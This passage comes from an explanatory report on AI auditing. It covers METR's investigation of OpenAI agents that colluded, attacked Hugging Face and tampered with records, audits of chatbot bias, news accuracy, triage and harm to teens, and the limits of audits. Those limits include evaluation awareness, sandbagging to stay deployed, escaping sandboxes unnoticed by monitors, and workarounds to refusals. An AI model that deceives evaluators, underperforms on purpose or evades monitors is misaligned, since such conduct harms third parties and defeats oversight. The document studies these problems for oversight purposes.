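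OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work and could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

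A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 9 September, which Senator Richard Blumenthal published, objected to the terms. It cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated them and allowed data from only a single week. The official period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the claim about a single week is nearly accurate. The official period excluded the agents' earlier message boards, which went back to May, and their intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

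Representative Greg Casar complained to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing information to the public. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the company. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony and can work with outside experts such as METR.

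METR had answered some of this in its report, stressing that OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and provided more data when asked. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The investigators also admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stood by their substantive conclusions.

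The restrictions give little reason to doubt that the agents collaborated, attacked Hugging Face and tampered with their records, and the findings are unflattering to OpenAI. But the critics are right that the investigation couldn't establish whether OpenAI had been careless or whether its repairs would work. The investigators' admission also suggests that a company can influence a report without asking for changes, because it can refuse the next investigation.

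### Failures of company practice

OpenAI answered some of the excluded questions itself, in a technical report published on the same day as METR's. It describes several missed warnings:

- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
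- **5 July:** After the shared service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and added protections, but the managers in charge of incident response didn't grasp that the agents had been communicating, or why that mattered.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents got around the new protections the next day.

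Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face a day later as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and had concluded by the next day that its agents were probably responsible.

In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, METR credited OpenAI with extensive monitoring of models used inside the company. On the same day, agents in an OpenAI test first gained administrator access to the shared service. This timing weakens METR's reassurance but doesn't strictly contradict it, because METR was praising the monitoring of internal use, not of tests. Still, a company that monitors one part of its work well may be missing trouble in another.

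OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Its plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and includes closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and tighter limits on their network access. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

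An auditor can also look for faults in a company's methods before those faults cause harm. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI ran experiments to test whether a malicious person could retrain it to cross one of the company's danger thresholds. The answer matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The review was deliberately narrow, and OpenAI wrote the guidelines on which recommendations would be in scope.

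### Do companies act on the findings?

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outside evaluations.

Researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these 211, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

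The researchers identified no specific and proportionate response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

The test is strict, so companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of findings it counts as unanswered. A company that repaired a fault quietly, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluators, would count as not having responded. Some companies also have a good reason for silence, since describing a weakness in detail might help attackers. The sample covers outside evaluations in general, so it doesn't show whether auditors with inside access get better results. They might, because they can raise a problem directly with the people able to fix it.

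The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings but that only one case led to binding action, so governments didn't make up for the companies' silence. They recommend formal rules for how companies respond to findings and how repairs are verified, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport. Casper has long argued for stronger audits, but the recommendation follows reasonably from the results. Even a rule that only required companies to reply to each serious finding would let outsiders tell whether a company had quietly fixed the problem or left it unfixed.

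| Finding | Auditor | Access | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for a reliable estimate of its abilities | METR | Final and "railfree" versions, with raw reasoning | OpenAI reported similar misbehaviour in its system card and told users to supervise the model's coding |
| Every system tested had vulnerable safeguards | AISI | At least black-box | Safeguards have improved in some models |
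| GPT-5.6 Sol seldom mentioned being tested | Apollo Research | Early access | OpenAI warned that the model might be hiding its awareness |
| Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet | AISI | Several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters | AISI contained the incident and investigated |
| About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers | OpenAI published its own report and a plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response |
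| OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b needed changes | METR | OpenAI's methods and results | OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group received 17 recommendations |

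## What have audits of public chatbots found?

Outsiders using only public products have found that chatbots often misreport the news, underestimate medical emergencies and give dangerous advice to testers posing as 13-year-olds. The evidence on racial bias is less clear. A 2024 audit found that GPT-4's advice varied widely with a person's name, but two 2026 audits of newer models found no clear differences.

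These auditors mostly had black-box access, through the chat page or an API, which lets a program send prompts automatically. They didn't need an agreement with the company, so they could choose their own questions and publish whatever they found. Unlike users who post a chatbot's mistakes online, they worked from a fixed set of questions.

### Changing only the name

In a paired-prompt audit, the auditor sends a chatbot two requests that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually a name, as in the résumé experiments with Emily and Lakisha. Any difference between the answers comes from the name or from the model's random variation, so auditors use many names and repeat each request many times to separate the two.

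In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 for advice about named people in 14 situations, such as buying a car from someone or setting a new lawyer's salary. They wrote each request at three levels of detail, which made 42 templates. They filled in each template with each of 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people and sent each version 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers.

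One request asked how much to offer for a bicycle that the named person was selling. Each average below covers 2,000 answers.

| What the prompt revealed about the bicycle | Average offer, white names | Average offer, Black names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $154 | $74 | $80 |
| Make, model and year | $342 | $338 | $4 |
| The same, plus a market value of $500 | $394 | $394 | $0 |

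When given no details, GPT-4 suggested offering Black sellers less than half as much as white sellers. The confidence intervals ran from $71 to $77 for Black names and from $147 to $161 for white names, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Offers also differed by sex, averaging $226 for white men, $86 for Black men, $81 for white women and $61 for Black women.

The gap disappeared when the prompt included a market value, which suggests an easy remedy for companies that build products on such models. Adding other details was less reliable. For a house, GPT-4's average offers to Black and white sellers were similar when the prompt gave no information about the property, but adding a description produced a gap of about $27,000 in favour of white sellers. In some answers, GPT-4 wrote that it assumed the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. That assumption may have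 caused the gap, but an outsider can't check whether it did.

The audit also measured the effect of names, which isn't quite the effect of race, because a name can suggest income or education as well. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of membership in the same group produced different average results. Two auditors could therefore disagree about the same model because one used names and the other stated the person's race.

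### Are newer models less biased?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 fictional profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), changing only the names. The models had to rate an applicant from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four applicants.

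The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. About two of these would look significant by chance even if the models were unbiased, so the researchers used a stricter test that corrects for this. None of the differences was significant under that test. In the rating task, Black names scored slightly higher than white ones, by 0.047 points.

A result like this is informative only if the audit could have detected a bias. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The audit would probably have caught a large bias in those rankings but could have missed a small one.

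The format of the test affected the answers at least as much as the names did. On average, models favoured the applicant listed first by 0.11 places. When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them as equal. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. A paired test that changes only the names may therefore reveal little about a recent model. Vohra and Ravikiran addressed this by also varying the quality of the applications and balancing it across groups, after which the models offered that description only 2 percent of the time.

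Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested for a well-documented bias among doctors, who tend to treat pain less in patients from racial minorities than in white patients. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, written cases in which only the patient's race and sex varied. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole set. The few differences that remained significant after correction within a single model favoured Black patients.

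The results are more reassuring about pain ratings than about drugs. They ruled out differences between groups of one point or more in rated pain on a ten-point scale. For strong opioids, however, the first of the paper's two studies couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Young and Matthews also insist on measuring how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. They cite an earlier test of a clinical AI agent that changed its decision in 8.7 percent of identical reruns, and in 17.9 percent of the reruns that called for caution with controlled drugs. If an auditor changed a patient's race and 18 percent of that agent's decisions about such drugs changed, race might not be the cause. An auditor who hadn't rerun identical prompts could easily report these changes as discrimination.

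The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The share of answers that gave the white male comparison patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital that checked only for racial bias could miss this variation.

Neither 2026 audit repeated the bicycle question, so neither shows that the bias found in 2024 has gone. The gap in GPT-4's bicycle answers was widest when the model had almost no information, whereas the newer audits supplied full applications or medical cases. The models may have improved, or the newer questions may have made them less likely to rely on stereotypes.

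### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest recent audit of chatbots' answers to everyday questions, which the EBU published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

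Journalists then reviewed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked for five things:

- whether the facts and direct quotes were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added opinions that weren't in the source
- whether it gave enough context for a non-expert

For each criterion, the journalist chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

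| Assistant | Answers reviewed | At least one significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's sourcing contributed a lot to the overall figure of 45 percent, which would be about 34 percent without Gemini. The accuracy figure, which measures how often the assistants got facts or quotes badly wrong, was 20 percent.

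One Gemini answer combined several faults. Asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact. Its link led to a video from the British newspaper the Telegraph that contained none of this information.

An outsider can't tell why Gemini did so much worse than the others. The cause could be the model, its search tool or hidden instructions about citing sources. Google could test each separately, but the broadcasters saw only the finished answers.

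The error rate also depends heavily on the questions. For "Is Trump starting a trade war?", 48 percent of answers had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

The broadcasters asked each assistant to use their own material where possible, which most people wouldn't do. They also have a stake in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their content. Reviewers couldn't see the assistants' names, which prevented them from favouring one company, but they could still have marked all four harshly. Project teams checked that the evidence supported each significant issue, which should have removed some unfair marks.

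The EBU and BBC don't seem to have published another round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 2025 figures. It also reported a survey in which 10 percent of people used chatbots for news, so errors now reach a sizeable audience.

Chatbots did better in a smaller test. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR, which had taken part in the EBU audit, worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked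 the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This result is compatible with the EBU audit, since a chatbot can reject a false claim and still cite the wrong source.

### Medical emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. By late February, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai had published a test of it in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the test the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

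The researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 medical specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers presented every scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender or lack of insurance. This produced 960 interactions (TechBriefly, 2026).

ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of the emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* gives two examples, diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) and impending respiratory failure. In both, the chatbot advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but the study's lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, said it struggled when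 the danger wasn't immediately obvious.

OpenAI says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). This doesn't dispute the figure, and it is a weak defence of a product that advises people how urgently to seek care. People are most likely to need that advice when the danger isn't obvious.

The 52 percent error rate applies only to emergencies, not to all of the chatbot's health advice. It also comes from fewer than 60 distinct cases, because only some of the scenarios were emergencies and the researchers reused each one 16 times. Real patients may describe their symptoms less completely than researchers do, or go to hospital whatever the chatbot advises, so the audit can't measure how many people the bad advice has harmed.

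### Chatbots and children

For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ChatGPT by posing as three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. Researchers used accounts in these roles to hold conversations of up to two hours, with 20 prompts for each child. They then sent all 60 prompts through the API 20 times, which produced 1,200 answers.

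CCDH judged 638 of the answers (53 percent) harmful. The rate was highest for eating disorders, at 66 percent, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*. Nearly half of the harmful answers also offered a personalised follow-up, which could encourage a child to keep going.

PBS reported that ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. When it refused a request, researchers could easily get around the refusal by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. ChatGPT also often shared useful information, such as a crisis hotline. OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact a professional or someone they trust. Sharing hotline numbers is consistent with that training, but OpenAI's response doesn't explain why ChatGPT also wrote the notes.

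CCDH later tested OpenAI's complaints process by filing 20 reports of harmful answers from the newer GPT-5, using an account registered to an Irish teenager. After two weeks, OpenAI had answered one, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI didn't say which report it was answering.

CCDH chose prompts about dangerous subjects, so its 53 percent failure rate doesn't apply to teenagers' conversations in general. If one in every 1,000 prompts from teenagers resembled CCDH's, and the failure rate were the same, about 5 in every 10,000 prompts would get a harmful answer. With many young users, that could still affect a lot of children, but only OpenAI has the records to estimate the real number.

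The API results may also differ from what a child would see, because the consumer product can have its own hidden prompt and filters. The long conversations on ordinary accounts are better evidence of what the product can do, while the API test gives a better idea of how consistently the model behaves that way.

### How long a finding lasts

By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, ChatGPT's default free model had changed from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. ChatGPT's 36 percent result was therefore for a model that most free users no longer got. Gemini's default model was still 2.5 Flash, so its result was probably less out of date.

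Repeating an audit shows whether a problem persists. The BBC had run a similar test on its own before the international one. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in the first test to 37 percent in the second. The assistants probably improved, but the questions had also changed and were less likely to be about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants.

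For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time. An auditor who asked each question only once could have recorded such a chatbot as right or wrong depending on the day.

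Full Fact's staff scored the answers by hand, which makes daily testing a lot of work, and the 22 questions cover very little of what people ask. The EBU audit covered more languages and countries but needed 271 journalists for a single round. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

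## When can a clean audit result be wrong?

A competent auditor under no pressure from the company can still clear a system that should not have passed. The auditor may have examined only the safest part of the company, or the model may have behaved better in the tests than it does in use. Customers may also be getting a different model from the one the auditor examined.

### Right about the part, wrong about the company

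Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole company from a finding about one part of it, even when that finding is correct. They describe four ways this can happen.

An auditor may examine the most visible or best-behaved system and overlook the others, a mistake called portfolio blindness. AI companies run many versions of their models, including research models, copies adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer's public chatbot is well controlled without noticing that the developer's staff use an unfiltered version that can edit the company's code.

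Settings can also change after the audit, which is called configuration drift. A month after a clean result, the marketplace might relax its shopping assistant's filter on medical questions or let the assistant remember past purchases, and the report would no longer describe the product. The report can also be wrong from the first day if the auditor tested a trial copy whose settings differed from the live version's.

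An audit that tests a system's parts separately can miss problems that arise when they work together. Suppose the shopping assistant has one tool that reads sellers' listings and another that places orders. Each may pass its own test, yet a misleading listing might lead the assistant to order something the customer never asked for. Testing parts separately can also make an audit too harsh, because good controls may keep a model with worrying abilities safe.

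Finally, an audit can correctly find a product secure but miss that the model itself is stored insecurely. A company might protect its public service with strict logins and usage limits but leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had approved. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

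Brundage and colleagues recommend judging the company as a whole, but this would be expensive. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and even AAL-2 can't rule out all four errors. Auditors could partly address the problem at lower cost by stating exactly which system they examined and which they didn't, though readers may still treat the result as a judgment of the company.

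### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a study by Apollo Research and the research training programme MATS, reported by The Decoder, leading models could tell tests from real use nearly as well as people could. The models picked up on patterns in formatting, web pages and known benchmarks, but they overestimated how often they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* measured awareness in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that it rose predictably with size.

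In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

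Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43 percent (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the model's internal activity seemed to connect its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. It also used different tests, so the two figures don't contradict each other. On Anthropic's measure, three slightly older Claude models scored between 32 and 36 percent.

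Neither figure shows how the model behaves outside tests. A model can consider whether it is in a test, decide that it isn't, and carry on as usual, or decide that it is and behave no differently. Even Anthropic's stricter measure leaves out the direction and size of any change in behavior, which is cheema's main complaint.

It also matters how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of real conversations too, its suspicions couldn't explain a difference in behavior between tests and use. The little evidence available suggests that models suspect a test less often in real use. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI found far lower test awareness when it evaluated its models on real use in December 2025 than in tests before release.

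Researchers have also tested whether changing a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that reducing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness decreased it. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers adjusted the internal activity of open models. Awareness significantly affected how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models. By contrast, Jonnalagadda (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added or removed sentences about being tested partway through a model's written reasoning and found little effect. These results may be compatible, because deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily remove the awareness it expressed.

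Auditors often can't tell how much a particular model's awareness of being tested affected its results. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research told Anthropic it couldn't rule out such awareness as a partial explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a repeat of AISI's cybersecurity test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives better training and awareness of the test as the possible explanations.

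An auditor can't solve this problem by keeping only the runs in which the model didn't mention suspecting a test. If the model mentions it in 96 percent of runs, only 8 of 200 runs would remain. Even if the model behaved well in all 8, its true failure rate could be as high as 31 percent (at 95 percent confidence), compared with 1.5 percent for 200 clean runs. The model might also have suspected a test in those 8 runs without writing it down. Anthropic chose its main case studies for one set of alignment tests from transcripts in which the model hadn't mentioned a test, but acknowledged that this was far from enough.

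Evaluation awareness is a better reason to doubt a clean result than to dismiss a bad one. In AISI's accidental attack on real targets, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

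### When the model recognises the user

Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues that kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The researchers used Claude Code, which can show the model the email address on the user's account. They invented or looked up details for 280 identities, split equally among well-known people in AI, made-up people at the same organisations, celebrities, and ordinary Americans. Claude received about 100 items per task under each identity.

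| What the researchers measured | Average change for well-known AI people, compared with ordinary users |
|---|---|
| Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said | −1.4 percentage points |
| Claude's confidence that it could solve a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
| Claude's grade for an answer, out of 10 | −0.11 points |
| How often Claude reasoned before stating its confidence in its own behaviour | +4.0 percentage points |

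These changes are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Some individuals produced larger changes. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 percentage points. Claude also gave her substantive help with borderline harmful requests 8.1 points more often than it gave ordinary users. The rate of such help was 13 points lower for the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

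The effect extends beyond Claude. Askell's identity lowered the stated confidence of 22 of 24 models from six families, and 16 of those decreases were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate test of GLM-5.2, a made-up employee of Redwood Research produced the second-largest change of all 280 identities, although the same identity ranked 37th with Claude. An auditor's email address alone might therefore affect some results.

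Auditors would have found little warning in the models' written reasoning. In the main Claude experiments, the models mentioned the user's identity in 0.84 percent of trials and a possible evaluation in 1.5 percent, though the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning. Older models mentioned such things more often. GLM-4.6 referred to the user's identity in 64 percent of its reasoning texts, while the newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 percent and still changed their answers.

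The study probably doesn't undermine most audits. It mainly measured what models said about themselves, and refusal rates hardly changed on average. The researchers also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot, where several tasks with clearer right answers had shown none. Still, many alignment tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on a real name. Auditors could check for this by repeating some tests under different identities, including ordinary ones.

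### Deliberate underperformance

A model is "sandbagging" if it deliberately does badly on a test, for example to stay below a threshold that would trigger extra safeguards. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case from Apollo Research's tests of Meta's Muse Spark. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (traps meant to tempt it into misbehaving), and underperformed so that it could stay in use.

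Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, according to IAPS. A written plan to fail is strong evidence of sandbagging, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against it, and is getting weaker. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. A model that can do more work without writing it down leaves less for an auditor to read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than they expected.

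An auditor can also fine-tune the model to check for hidden abilities. If the model's score jumps after a few examples, it probably had the ability already. If the score stays low, the model may lack the ability, or the auditor may not have found the right way to bring it out. A low score is therefore better evidence of a lower bound on the model's ability than of an upper bound. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-1 audit can't detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to reveal, and they recommend using the model's internals to look for sandbagging from AAL-2 upwards.

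Scores can also be too high if a model has trained on the test, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep an auditor's questions or train on them without permission. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive "canary" data among the questions. If a later model can reproduce that data, it has probably trained on the test.

### Is it the same model?

Model substitution is when a provider covertly answers with a different model from the one the customer pays for, usually to save money. An auditor could test the advertised model and miss that many customers are getting a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that this is hard to detect from outside because only the provider knows which model produced an answer. An auditor can ask the model what it is, compare its benchmark scores with the expected ones, or test whether its answers follow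 the same statistical pattern as the advertised model's.

Partial substitution is harder to spot. If a provider used the cheaper model for 5 percent of requests, an auditor who sent 20 requests would have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it. With 200 requests, the auditor would expect about 10 substituted answers, but would still have to tell them apart from the other 190.

*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test for this situation. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model, calculates how likely the copy would be to produce each returned answer, and checks whether too many of them are unlikely. This requires the weights, so it suits open-weight models or auditors with deep access. The test must also allow for honest differences in how providers run the same model. *API-TAIL* sets a limit of 10 percent on the chance of wrongly flagging any honest provider in its tests. An auditor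 who checked 50 honest providers at that rate could wrongly flag five, so a flag should lead to further investigation before any accusation.

Customers can also get a different model without any deception. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's protective filters affected outside tests of Fable 5. When a filter flagged a prompt in Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so evaluators who didn't check the log could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Through the API, the same prompts produced refusals unless the evaluator chose to send them to Opus 4.8.

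Substitution during an audit is a more serious problem because the company knows when the auditor is testing. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with manipulated answers suggests that more queries may not help an auditor who sees only outputs.

### Checking real use

Auditors can sample records of real use, which avoids many of the clues a model could use to recognize a test. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI found "calculator hacking", a fault from the training of GPT-5.1, when it reviewed real use in 2025. But sampling finds problems only after they have affected someone, and a small sample is likely to miss rare ones. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. The auditor also depends on the company for the records.

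An audit can also be wrong because it relies on an honest search that missed something. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed this in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as severe.

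Continuous monitoring can catch changes that a yearly audit would miss. Brundage and colleagues would monitor settings and behaviour continuously, and would review slower-changing things such as governance once or twice a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further, arguing that pre-release tests should no longer be the main form of control. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and requiring repeated authorisation.

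Monitors can also miss misbehaviour. AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

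### Letting findings expire

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" as one way to make audit findings expire. The certificate lists the model version, the safety settings and the way customers access the model, and it lapses or drops to a lower level if any of these changes materially. Information security and aviation already have similar rules, but companies update AI systems far more often than most certified products.

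AISI has suggested retesting a model after changes such as adding web search, letting customers fine-tune it, or increasing the amount of text it can handle at once. It also suggests retesting after outside developments, such as new software that lets people get more out of an existing model. These developments can make an audit finding outdated even if the company changes nothing.

It is hard to decide which changes should invalidate an audit. If every edit to the shopping assistant's hidden prompt cancelled its certificate, the marketplace would almost never have a valid one. If only a new model cancelled it, the marketplace could remove a safety filter and keep the certificate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. As a reasonable compromise, the marketplace could rerun a short set of safety questions after each edit and repeat the full audit only if the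 results got worse, although the short test would miss faults that its questions don't cover.

### Proving which model answered

Expiry conditions work only if the auditor can tell that the model has changed. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop a statistical "signature" of the model they tested and check it against the model customers use. Like the test in *API-TAIL*, this gives only a probability that the two models are the same.

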